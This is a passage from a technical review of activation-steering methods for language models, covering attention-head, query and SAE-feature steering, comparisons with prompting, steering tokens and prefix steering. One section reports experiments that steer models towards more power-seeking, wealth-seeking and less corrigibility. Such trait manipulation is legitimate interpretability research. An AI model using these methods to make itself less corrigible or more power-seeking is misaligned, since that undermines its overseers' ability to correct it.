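For keys, however, the result depends on whether one adds the vector before or after the rotation. Adding it afterward still changes every score by the same amount, so the effect cancels. If one adds it before, the model rotates it by a different angle at each position. Suppose a head has two dimensions and rotates vectors by 30 degrees per token, and the query and the added vector are both (1, 0). This example omits the scaling by √d.

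| Distance from the current token | Relative angle | Change in score | Factor before normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 180° | −1 | 0.37 |

The same key vector at every token therefore makes the head attend more to tokens at some distances than at others. Real heads rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, and the slow pairs barely rotate within a short prompt, so the effect may be small. But it isn't zero, so the proof doesn't justify skipping the experiment. Keys also look promising in Torop and colleagues' measurements, where a larger share of key spaces than of head outputs separates texts with a trait from texts without it.

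The same gap affects their second proposition. In a method they call Communication Steering, they add a single vector to the input from which a layer computes its queries, keys and values. They prove that this is equivalent to steering the queries and values with equal strength. The proof depends on the change in the keys cancelling, but with rotary encoding it doesn't cancel, because the change comes before the rotation. The equivalence is therefore only approximate in these two models.

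### How well does steering inside the head work?

Torop and colleagues compared DISCO with seven other places to add a mean-difference vector. They used TruthfulQA and questions about power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept goals that are less helpful, honest or harmless). They tried to increase each trait in one experiment and reduce it in another. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (clearly rejects the behaviour) to 4 (embraces it without ethical reservations).

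The table gives LLaMA 3.1 8B's result first and Gemma 2 9B's second. "Attention input" refers to Communication Steering. Lower is better in the rows marked "less". The TruthfulQA rows are percentages.

| Goal | No steering | Residual stream | Head outputs | Attention input | Queries | Values | Queries and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More power-seeking | 1.83 / 1.62 | 2.49 / 2.57 | 2.62 / 2.27 | 2.91 / 2.61 | 2.54 / 1.73 | 2.98 / 2.57 | 3.11 / 2.70 |
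| Less power-seeking | 1.83 / 1.62 | 1.33 / 1.14 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 1.32 / 1.30 | 1.22 / 1.49 | 1.31 / 1.34 | 1.25 / 1.24 |
| More corrigible | 1.94 / 1.56 | 2.78 / 2.45 | 2.59 / 1.87 | 2.99 / 3.03 | 3.29 / 2.66 | 2.93 / 3.17 | 3.49 / 3.61 |
| Less corrigible | 1.94 / 1.56 | 1.54 / 1.23 | 1.72 / 1.66 | 1.37 / 1.20 | 1.66 / 1.34 | 1.28 / 1.18 | 1.33 / 1.13 |
| More wealth-seeking | 1.71 / 1.56 | 2.11 / 2.09 | 2.14 / 1.87 | 2.25 / 1.94 | 2.05 / 1.66 | 2.43 / 2.25 | 2.47 / 2.13 |
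| Less wealth-seeking | 1.71 / 1.56 | 1.40 / 1.27 | 1.32 / 1.16 | 1.38 / 1.09 | 1.58 / 1.35 | 1.24 / 1.17 | 1.17 / 1.08 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 72.0 / 83.5 | 81.5 / 84.0 | 78.6 / 84.0 | 82.7 / 86.0 | 84.4 / 86.8 | 79.0 / 86.0 | 84.4 / 87.7 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 46.1 / 67.5 | 77.0 / 79.4 | 67.1 / 67.5 | 82.3 / 90.5 | 65.8 / 75.7 | 83.1 / 82.7 | 80.7 / 86.4 |

Some version of DISCO came first in 13 of the 16 experiments. Its largest lead was 19.1%, for making Gemma more corrigible (3.61 against 3.03). Counting the best of three versions favours DISCO only slightly, because the version that steers both queries and values by itself beats every other method in 12 of the 16.

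Some of these wins are too small to mean anything. The TruthfulQA test set had 243 questions, so the 1.7-point lead over the attention input in the multiple-choice test is four questions for each model, and Llama's 0.8-point lead in the open-ended test is two. But the lead in making Gemma more corrigible is far larger than the sampling error.

All three losses were in Gemma. In the open-ended test, steering the attention input was better by about ten questions. Steering the MLP output was best for reducing power-seeking (1.11), and steering the attention output was best for reducing wealth-seeking (1.02). These scores are close to the minimum of 1, which leaves little room for any method to stand out.

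#### What did it cost in quality?

For the three behaviours, Torop and colleagues held every method to the same limit on degraded answers. GPT-4o marked an answer as degraded if it was ungrammatical or repetitive, or made no sense as a reply. For each method, they found the greatest strength at which no more than 3% of the answers to validation questions were degraded, and chose the best strength up to that maximum. But with about 100 validation questions, 3% is only three answers, so one or two odd judgements could change the maximum strength. They don't report how many of the test answers were degraded.

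These limits help explain why separate strengths are useful. When Torop and colleagues steered every head, the maximum usable strength was three to eight times as high for the queries as for the values. Steering the attention input steers both equally, so the values' lower limit caps its strength. DISCO can steer the queries much more strongly for the same loss in quality.

Query steering did best in the multiple-choice test, where it matched or beat value steering in both models. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains both the right and the wrong answer, and steering the query can shift attention between them. Value steering was better on open-ended questions, where the right answer isn't in the prompt. These results fit the limits that the proposition implies for each method, but they cover only two tasks.

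#### Why don't head outputs always win?

In these experiments, steering head outputs did better than steering the residual stream in five cases and worse in ten, with one tie. This seems to contradict Izawa and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found a clear advantage for steering three heads.

The studies steer different traits, and they also choose heads differently. Torop and colleagues chose heads by how accurately they separate the two kinds of text, and their search often selected hundreds (832 for making Llama more power-seeking). A head can separate two sets of texts perfectly while adding very little to the residual stream. The contribution score also accounts for how much a head adds, and it selected only three heads. Testing both selection methods on the same traits would show whether the choice of heads explains the difference.

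For now, the best part to steer depends on what the user wants to change. Steering three well-chosen heads looks best for style, especially if the text has to stay coherent. Steering queries and values together has the best results for broader behaviours, but it involves more heads and more settings to tune.

### Steering only some positions

Torop and colleagues add their vectors at every token, and Izawa and colleagues add theirs at every token of the answer, so neither experiment can show whether function tokens are good places to steer. But the algebra shows what would change if we steered only function tokens.

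Adding βv\* only to the values of function tokens shifts the head's output by aβv\*, where a is the share of the head's attention that goes to those tokens. The shift is 40% of βv\* in a head that gives them 40% of its attention, and close to zero in a head that attends almost entirely to the start of the text. β would therefore need to be larger than when steering every value, and the β needed would still vary from head to head.

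Key steering also no longer cancels out, because the added vector now changes the scores of function tokens but not of other tokens. SEKA emphasizes marked words this way. Applied to function tokens, its method would resemble the bias that Dangal and Shakya tried, except that the change in score would depend on the query.

Steering the queries at function tokens, such as commas, would be the more interesting experiment. It would change which earlier tokens a comma attends to, without directly changing how much attention later tokens give the comma. If commas collect the context the model needs for its next prediction, steering their queries should change the output more than steering the queries at an equal number of nouns and verbs.

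## What do sparse query features add?

Torop and colleagues steer queries by adding one fixed vector per head. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas instead write each query as a sum of SAE features and adjust those features in many small steps. They expect steering the queries to disturb the model less than steering the residual stream, and they expect sparse features to keep one trait from changing along with another.

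### From a draft to a steered answer

The method requires labelled examples of every trait, such as short, safe and long paths through a maze. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas fine-tune the model on the task for one pass through the training data, then freeze its weights. They train a separate SAE on each head's queries in one middle layer (layer 17 in Qwen3 4B, layer 15 in Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B). The SAEs are small. Those for Llama have 512 features for a 128-entry query, or four features per entry, compared with sixteen in the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues train.

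The researchers then build a prototype for each trait by running the trait's examples through the model, encoding the queries, and averaging the resulting codes, which are lists of feature coefficients. An earlier version of the work, *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2025), gives the code separate entries for every position in the text. Its prototype therefore averages the entries for the 40th token, for example, across all the examples, even if that token is a comma in one and a noun in another.

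The model first writes a draft answer without steering. The SAEs encode the draft's queries as a code z, and an optimizer moves z towards the target prototype. The decoder then turns z back into queries, which replace the original ones, and the later layers continue. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas say only that generation then proceeds normally. But z was computed from the draft's tokens, and the steered answer will have different tokens, so it is unclear which edit each new token gets.

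Drafting first roughly doubles the computation, because the model writes two answers, and the user has to wait for the draft to finish. In the maze experiments, the optimizer also needed 131 to 422 steps on average, depending on the model and the target. These steps take little computation because they use only the code and the prototypes and don't run the model.

### One step with two prototypes

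The optimizer increases a score P, which compares the distances from z to all the prototypes:

P = exp(−d_target) ÷ Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

Here dₖ is the squared distance from z to prototype k. Each step moves z in the direction that increases log P fastest, multiplied by a step size η. With only two prototypes, c_target and c_other, the step simplifies to

z ← z + 2η(1 − P)(c_target − c_other)

Suppose the code has two features, the "safe" prototype is (1, 0), the "short" prototype is (0, 1), and the draft's code is (0.2, 0.8). The squared distances from the draft's code are 1.28 to "safe" and 0.08 to "short", which gives P = 0.23. With η = 0.5, the value used for Qwen and Llama in the maze task, the step is 0.77 × (1, −1), and the new code is (0.97, 0.03). P is now 0.87, so the next step is only 0.13 × (1, −1).

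With two traits, the direction in both steps is the same mean-difference vector, computed on codes instead of activations, so the optimizer sets only the distance moved. This distance is larger for drafts further from the target. With three or more prototypes, the direction also depends on the draft, because prototypes near z get more weight.

The second step also overshoots the prototype, to (1.10, −0.10). The optimizer stops when the squared length of the gradient falls to 0.001, which in this example happens at about (1.62, −0.62). That code is more extreme than the average safe path and has a negative coefficient, which the encoder can't produce. The optimizer would stop sooner if the prototypes were further apart, so how far it goes in practice depends on distances that Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas don't report.

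### Paths through a maze

The main experiment uses Textualized Gridworld, in which the prompt describes a grid with walls, a start and a goal, and the model writes a path cell by cell. The target is the shortest path, the safest path (the one with the fewest cells next to walls) or a long path that visits no cell twice. A program checks that the path breaks no rule and is as short or as safe as possible or, for the long target, at least as long as one that a search program found. The test set has about 3,050 mazes.

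The table shows the results for safe paths. Each cell gives two percentages, the success rate and then the share of outputs that break a rule, such as by going through a wall. "Dense" means the method works on the query itself, without an SAE.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 3.7 / 55.5 | 3.3 / 76.0 | 2.7 / 51.2 |
| Residual stream, fixed vector | 4.2 / 39.6 | 8.7 / 38.9 | 4.2 / 39.6 |
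| Head outputs, fixed vector | 9.2 / 18.3 | 4.7 / 48.5 | 6.4 / 65.9 |
| Sparse queries, fixed vector | 14.2 / 23.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 | 7.9 / 47.5 |
| Dense queries, optimized | 14.8 / 23.5 | 9.4 / 55.0 | 9.3 / 45.8 |
| Sparse queries, optimized | 15.2 / 20.1 | 10.4 / 52.3 | 9.6 / 43.0 |

The full method has the highest success rate in all three models, but even in Qwen it finds a safest path in fewer than one in six mazes. Most of Qwen's 11-point gain over steering the residual stream comes from steering queries instead. A fixed vector on sparse queries gains 10 points, and optimizing the code adds 1.0. The sparse version beats the dense one by only 0.4 points. Switching to queries accounts for 3.7 of the 5.4 points gained in Llama and about half of the 1.7 points gained in Phi.

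A difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance with 3,050 mazes. But the sparse version beat the dense version in all nine combinations of model and target, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, so sparsity probably helps a little.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas suggest that query steering reroutes a path without breaking the rules. The results for Qwen fit this, although steering the head outputs breaks slightly fewer rules. In Phi, however, more than half of the paths break a rule under the full method, compared with 38.9% when the residual stream is steered. The full method also breaks more rules in Llama.

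The full method's advantage over steering the residual stream is smaller for short paths, which the fine-tuned models already tend to write. Steering the residual stream succeeds in 53.9% of Qwen's mazes and the full method in 55.5%. For long paths, the rates are 5.6% and 8.4%. On mazes larger than those in training, Qwen's success rate for safe paths falls to 2.0% with residual stream steering and 4.7% with the full method.

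Mazes suit query steering because the prompt contains everything the model needs, and changing a query changes which cells a head attends to. In one maze, steering towards a long path cut the goal's share of the attention on grid cells from 31% to 12%, which might keep the model from heading straight to the goal. But this is a single example, and it doesn't establish that the change in attention caused the longer path.

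Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tried replacing the draft's code with the target prototype instead of moving the code towards it. In one setting, this found 11.9% of Qwen's safest paths and broke the rules in about a third of cases. This makes sense because a prototype averages over many mazes and loses the details of each one.

The models were fine-tuned on the task before being steered. This fine-tuning presumably included all three kinds of path, so steering had to select among skills the models had just learned. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on a model without this training.

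### Feedback on code

In another experiment, Phi gives students feedback on C++ programs, and steering is meant to control the feedback's level in Bloom's taxonomy. Teachers use this taxonomy to rank kinds of thinking: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. Claude wrote the 3,000 programs and the example feedback. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the level of each steered response. The table gives the percentage of responses at the intended level, averaged over the six levels.

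| Method | GPT-4o as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, fixed vector | 22.2 | 25.0 |
| Head outputs, fixed vector | 16.0 | 10.1 |
| Dense queries, fixed vector | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Sparse queries, fixed vector | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| Dense queries, optimized | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Sparse queries, optimized | 25.4 | 27.1 |

A method that ignores the target level averages 16.7% across the six levels, however it distributes its responses. If every response were "evaluate", for example, the method would score 100% at that level and zero at the other five. With GPT-4o as judge, the full method scores 8.7 points above this baseline and the residual stream scores 5.5 above it.

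Fixed query vectors scored close to chance because they barely changed the feedback. With the fixed vector on dense queries, Claude classified about 43.7% of the responses as "evaluate" whichever level was the target. The vectors may have been too weak, since Torop and colleagues found that queries tolerate much stronger steering than values do.

The gain therefore comes from different sources than in the maze task. With GPT-4o as judge, moving a fixed vector from the residual stream to the queries lost 5.7 points. Optimizing the dense query recovered 4.6, and sparse features added another 4.3. One possible reason is that the prompt doesn't contain the level of the feedback, so drawing on different parts of the prompt helps less than it does with a maze.

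The control is still weak. When the target was "create", GPT-4o classified 18.4% of the full method's responses as "create" and 42.3% as "evaluate", the level Phi usually produces. Steering the residual stream worked better for "analyze" (46.4% compared with 31.0%) and worse for most other levels.

Encoding and decoding the queries with the SAE may change the output even without steering. One variant of the method penalizes the optimizer for moving far from the draft's code, and 73% to 80% of its responses were "evaluate", whatever the target. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas explain that the penalty keeps the code from reaching the other prototypes. But a code that stays near the draft's should produce feedback like the unsteered model's, and only about 44% of that is "evaluate" if the ineffective fixed vector is a guide. They don't report a run that encodes and decodes the draft without moving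 the code, which would measure the SAE's own effect.

They also rated the responses for concept, instruction and fluency, as in *AxBench*. The full method had the best combined score at five of the six levels, but these scores are too high because they are harmonic means of the average ratings. At "understand", the averages were 0.468, 1.940 and 1.976, which gives the reported 0.950. *AxBench* calculates the harmonic mean for each response separately, so a response that lacks the concept gets zero. If the judge gives whole numbers, at most 46.8% of the responses can contain the concept, and the average under *AxBench*'s rule would be at most about 0.70. At "create", the full method's 0.764 is hardly better than the 0.756 for the fixed vector on dense queries, an intervention that had almost no effect.

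### Truthfulness and distortion

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas's TruthfulQA experiment compares optimization with fixed vectors using only dense queries, so it provides no evidence about sparse features. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, in percent. Distortion is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the unsteered model's predictions.

| Method | Qwen, score | Qwen, distortion | Llama, score | Llama, distortion |
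|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5 | none | 73.7 | none |
| Head outputs, fixed vector | 67.8 | 0.010 | 74.2 | 0.033 |
| Residual stream, fixed vector | 69.1 | 0.107 | 75.7 | 0.064 |
| Dense queries, fixed vector | 70.8 | 0.031 | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Dense queries, optimized | 74.1 | 0.002 | 79.3 | 0.001 |

Optimization scores highest in both models, but its lead in Llama is only 0.6 points. That would be a difference of one or two questions on a test set the size of Torop and colleagues'.

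The difference in distortion is much larger. Llama's average of 0.0013 is about the same as moving two answers from 50% each to 55% and 45%. Even its largest shift, 0.016, is about the same as moving them from 50% each to two thirds and one third. A shift of that size would change the chosen word only where the top candidates already had similar probabilities. The method still raised the score by more than 5 points, so the right answer must often have been a close second.

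The low distortion seems to come more from optimization than from steering the queries. In Qwen, a fixed vector distorts the probabilities less when applied to the queries than to the residual stream, but in Llama it distorts them more. These results use only one steering strength per method, so a different strength might reverse either one.

Two other measurements favour the queries. When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas intervened at layer 17 with a fixed strength, changing the residual stream altered later activations 10 to 100 times as much as changing the queries did. This is partly because the same strength doesn't produce the same amount of steering in both. A change to the residual stream goes directly to every later layer, while a change to a query first has to pass through the softmax, where most of it may disappear.

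They also increased the steering strength gradually and plotted task success against distortion. Query steering achieved similar success with much less distortion. This comparison is fairer because it holds task success constant. Together with the Llama result, it suggests that query steering can cause little distortion, but doesn't always.

### What does sparsity contribute?

To isolate the effect of sparsity, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained a second set of autoencoders that differ from their SAEs only in the penalty. The SAEs penalize the absolute values of the coefficients (an L1 penalty), whereas the second set penalizes their squares (an L2 penalty), which makes the coefficients small but rarely zero.

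They then steered towards one kind of path and measured drift, the relative change in distance to the other prototypes. If the target is "long" and the distance to "safe" goes from 10 to 10.4, the drift is 0.04. Drift was up to 4.9 times as large with the L2 penalty as with L1, with the maximum for short paths in Qwen at a penalty weight of 0.03. At 0.003, the weight used for the task results, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2.5.

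Less drift isn't necessarily better, though. The score P rises when z moves away from the other prototypes as well as towards the target, so the optimizer is meant to produce some drift. The measure also compares distances in the codes rather than traits in the text. The better feedback scores with sparse queries are more direct evidence that sparsity helps, although they come from one model and one task.

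In the 2025 version, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used the codes to classify feedback by its nearest prototype, and more sparsity made this less accurate. With 300 examples per level, accuracy at layer 15 was 43.1% with the weakest sparsity penalty and 37.2% with the strongest. The weakest penalty also gave the highest accuracy at the other two layers they tested. They nevertheless conclude that stronger penalties separate the levels better.

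The experiments also leave out optimizing sparse features of the residual stream, the comparison that would best separate the effect of the steering site from that of the method. The 2025 version reports that this had no meaningful effect on the output, but gives no scores. In the one example it prints, the steered feedback is garbled and contains the non-word "understandingareness". That is a sign of a badly trained SAE or too strong a push, and either could be fixed. Until someone runs this comparison properly, we can't tell whether sparse optimization has to be applied to the queries to work.

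### Other sparse features of attention

Researchers have mostly used SAEs on attention to explain models, not to steer them. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers in models of up to 2 billion parameters and found features for long-range context, short-range context and continuing repeated sequences. They also estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do several unrelated jobs. If that holds in larger models, adding a vector to a whole head risks disturbing its other jobs, which is a good reason to steer finer units.

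*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a layer's heads with a much larger set of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at each token. Each simple head writes along a single direction, like an SAE feature. Unlike an SAE, which computes a feature from the finished activation at one position, a simple head computes its output from earlier tokens, so one can also see which tokens the information came from. This would let one steer a single feature at its source.

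A feature that is easy to interpret may still be useless for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the text from features that make the model write about it, and finds that the second kind works much better for steering. Its analysis covers only the residual stream. Prototypes don't separate the two kinds, since they average every feature that is active in the examples.

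In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) measured control inside attention. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for this, including on the queries of the heads that copy the right name to the output.

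To edit an activation, they remove a few of its features and add a few from a sentence with, say, a different name. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as when they swap in the other sentence's whole activation. For comparison, they built a dictionary from labels, in which each feature is the average activation for one name or one word order, minus the overall average. Swapping a single feature from this dictionary succeeded in over 80% of cases.

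The SAEs did worse. With SAEs trained on the task's sentences, editing two to six features could change the order of the two names but could change the predicted name only slightly. SAEs trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more features, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task's sentences with their feature directions fixed at random. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also train their SAEs on task data, so their results are weak evidence about how well a general-purpose dictionary of query features would work.

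Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, and better ones may close the gap. According to a follow-up listed in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025), SAE features steer as well on the same task as features built from labels.

Even after tuning, SAEs trained on queries can miss a trait that affects what a head does. In one of the heads that copy the name, the queries contain both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either one affects the output by about the same amount. Yet over a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned many features for the name to predict and few for the repeated one. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to the repeated name's slightly smaller contribution to the activation. If a trait is missing from the dictionary, no adjustment of the sparse code can target it.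 Optimizing the dense query avoids this problem because the full query still contains the trait.

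## How does this control compare with prompting and training?

*AxBench* compares prompting and fine-tuning with steering vectors and SAE features on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It steers only the residual stream and doesn't vary the token position, so its ranking doesn't cover function tokens or attention features. Its results for prompting and fine-tuning are still a baseline for those methods.

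### Prompting comes first on *AxBench*

For each model, the benchmark uses 500 concepts at each of two layers, mostly taken from automatic descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses that include it, and the model under test answers 72 requests normally. The steering methods learn from both sets, while fine-tuning uses only the responses that include the concept. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction goes before the user's request.

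The model then answers ten everyday requests per concept with each method. Five are used to choose the steering strength, and the other five determine the score. The score is again the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, and ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows the results at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
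| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 |

The mean-difference vector's average score was 0.322. A response scores 0 if any of its ratings is zero and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so between 16% and 32% of the vector's responses were acceptable. With prompting, at least 54% of the same model's responses were acceptable.

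As with the sycophancy probes, methods that detected a concept well didn't always steer well. The mean-difference vector was among the best methods for detecting which texts contained a concept, and the probe was almost as good. SAE features were poor detectors when *AxBench* chose them by their descriptions. Choosing them with labelled examples greatly improved detection, but their average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

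### Better labels for SAE features

Bad feature descriptions may partly explain why SAEs ranked low. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They measured the share of tokens in each post at which a feature was active, then kept the 50 features that best matched a given tag, meaning their share was high in posts with the tag and low in the others. They also required some evidence that the feature affects the model's output.

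Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored around 0.6 on several sites, about the same as LoRA on *AxBench*. Prompting scored higher. The comparison with LoRA favors steering because the concepts are different. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags for which the SAE has a good feature, and prompting also scored higher on these tags than on *AxBench*'s concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier.

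Easier concepts are only part of the explanation, though. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the old descriptions, their selected features still did better than random ones. On the concept rating alone, feature steering nearly matched prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

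### Imitating what a prompt does

The result that does change the ranking comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They take a response written under a steering prompt and run it through the model twice, with and without that prompt. At each token, the difference between the two activations is what the prompt contributed. They then train a small edit to reproduce these differences:

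h ← h + αλ(h)v

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The direction v is the same at every token, but λ adjusts the strength of the push to the token's current activation. If w · h + b is 2 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a name, the full stop gets a push of 2αv and the name gets none. Training adjusts v, w and b to minimize the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations, excluding responses in which the prompt failed.

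Heyman and Vandeputte compared this control with prompting on *AxBench* and on three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). The persona columns show how strongly the text expresses the trait, out of 100, when the steering strength is set so that the text is as coherent as it is with prompting. "Fixed" means that the steering is equally strong for every token.

| Method | Persona, Llama 3.2 3B | Persona, Llama 3.1 8B | Persona, Qwen2.5 7B | *AxBench*, Gemma 2B | *AxBench*, Gemma 9B |
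|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Imitation, fixed, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitation, variable, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Imitation, fixed, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitation, variable, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

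The variable version, applied in all layers, beats a plain instruction in every column, but the lead is clear only for Qwen and Gemma 2B. On Gemma 2B, its answers were noticeably less relevant. Most of the improvement over the mean-difference vector comes from imitating the prompt and steering every layer. Varying the strength by token adds 9 to 25 points on the personas when only one layer is steered, but little when all layers are.

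#### Where does a prompt act?

Heyman and Vandeputte also looked at where prompts change activations most. In their examples, from Llama 3.2 3B prompted to be sycophantic, the changes were largest at sentence markers and at points where the text could turn towards or away from flattery. This fits the proposal to steer at function tokens better than most steering evidence does, because nobody told the model to use those positions.

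This evidence is still weak. The pattern comes from inspecting a few responses, without a count by kind of token. Activations at full stops can be unusually large, which might make changes to them larger too, and a large change isn't necessarily important. When the researchers pushed every token equally at layer 16, the changes had begun to follow the same pattern by layer 26. The later layers seem to redistribute a uniform push by themselves, so a user may not need to pick the tokens.

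#### Format instructions

Prompting still worked better than steering for most formatting instructions, such as writing in lowercase. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Steering did better than prompting on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Some instructions contain a number, as in "include two sections", and a single vector for "sections" can't specify how many.

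Combining prompting with steering worked best. When variable steering in one layer was added to the prompt, the success rate rose from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

### Steering tokens are not function tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train new "steering tokens" to control a model. Each one stands for an instruction such as "answer in Spanish", unlike function tokens, which are ordinary tokens like "the" that are already in the model's vocabulary. A user adds a steering token to the end of the prompt, and the model processes it like any other token, without any edits to the activations.

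A steering token is trained by running the same frozen model on two versions of a request, one with the instruction in words and the other with the steering token instead. Training changes only the token's embedding, the vector that enters the model's first layer, until the model makes nearly the same predictions in both cases. Tokens were trained this way for 15 behaviours that a program can check, including languages, lengths and letter case.

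They also train a composition token, which joins two steering tokens. They train it on pairs drawn from 11 behaviours and leave out the other four. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3 8B's responses that satisfied every instruction. "New" combinations include at least one of the four behaviours left out.

| Method | Two behaviours | Two, new | Three behaviours | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
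| Mean-difference vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA weights | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Plain instruction | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Joined by the word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Joined by the composition token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Composition token and instruction | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

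Steering tokens beat a plain instruction by about five points on new combinations and roughly match it on the others. The test on new combinations is limited because the four behaviours still have their own trained steering tokens, and only combining them with other behaviours is new. The word "and", a function token, has part of the composition token's effect, raising success on the hardest combinations from 33.2% to 47.1%.

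Steering tokens don't outperform written instructions on every model. Radevski and colleagues tested new pairs and triples of behaviours on seven models. Of the 14 comparisons, steering tokens did better than instructions in eight, worse in five and equally well in one. Gemma 3 4B did worse with steering tokens on both pairs and triples. Using steering tokens together with the written instruction beat the instruction alone in all 14 comparisons, by up to 12.7 points (Llama 3 8B, three behaviours).

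When three behaviours are combined, steering tokens are also more sensitive to order than written instructions are. Reordering the tokens changed Qwen3 8B's success rate by an average of 25.5 points, compared with 18.1 for written instructions. The experiments tested only constraints that a program can check, so they provide no evidence about tone or personality.

### Steering only the start of a response

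A prompt comes before the response but affects all of it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether brief steering can do the same. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary mean-difference vector at the last prompt token, and in some runs also at the next four tokens, then stops. When it steers only one token, it uses the same position as Zhang and colleagues' newline steering.

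Zhu and Zhu also prove that steering one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a word to the prompt. Suppose the last prompt token has a weight of 1 before normalizing and a value of 0, and the added word would have a weight of 3 and a value of 4. All other tokens together have a weight of 4 and an average value of 1. With the added word, the head's output is

(4 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 4) ÷ (4 + 1 + 3) = 2

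Without it, the last token can play both parts if steering gives it the combined weight of 4 and the average value of 3:

(4 × 1 + 4 × 3) ÷ (4 + 4) = 2

This works if some direction changes how much attention the token gets without changing its value. But the proof covers one head at one layer and holds everything else fixed. The required vector also depends on the query, so a vector that works at one token may not work at a later one. A steered token could plausibly act like a short prompt, but the result doesn't show that the whole model would behave the same way.

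#### What it achieves

Prefix Steering was tested on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response, and the models lost less accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry", and it continued to refuse without further steering.

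Steering works better than prompting on some tasks but not others. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering was stronger at making models refuse harmful requests and at getting the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box such answers by default, which an instruction to use plain text has to overcome.

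The plain-text result is also relevant to newline steering, for which Zhang and colleagues reported mostly one-word answers. In these experiments, the final answer comes after a stretch of reasoning, long after steering has ended. The experiments don't show whether the effect persists through attention or through the words already written. They also don't compare function tokens with content tokens, because steering always starts at the end of the prompt.

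A single token needs a stronger push to match the effect of many. If the added vector barely changes the attention weights, the matching strength is

β = λ × (attention on all steered tokens ÷ attention on the single token)

where λ is the strength used at every token. If the steered tokens hold 30% of a head's attention and the last prompt token holds 3%, β is 10λ. When Zhu and Zhu tried several strengths, the predicted one gave the closest match in attention output. This may be part of why single tokens tolerate much stronger steering in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

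### Why a stronger push can make a word less likely

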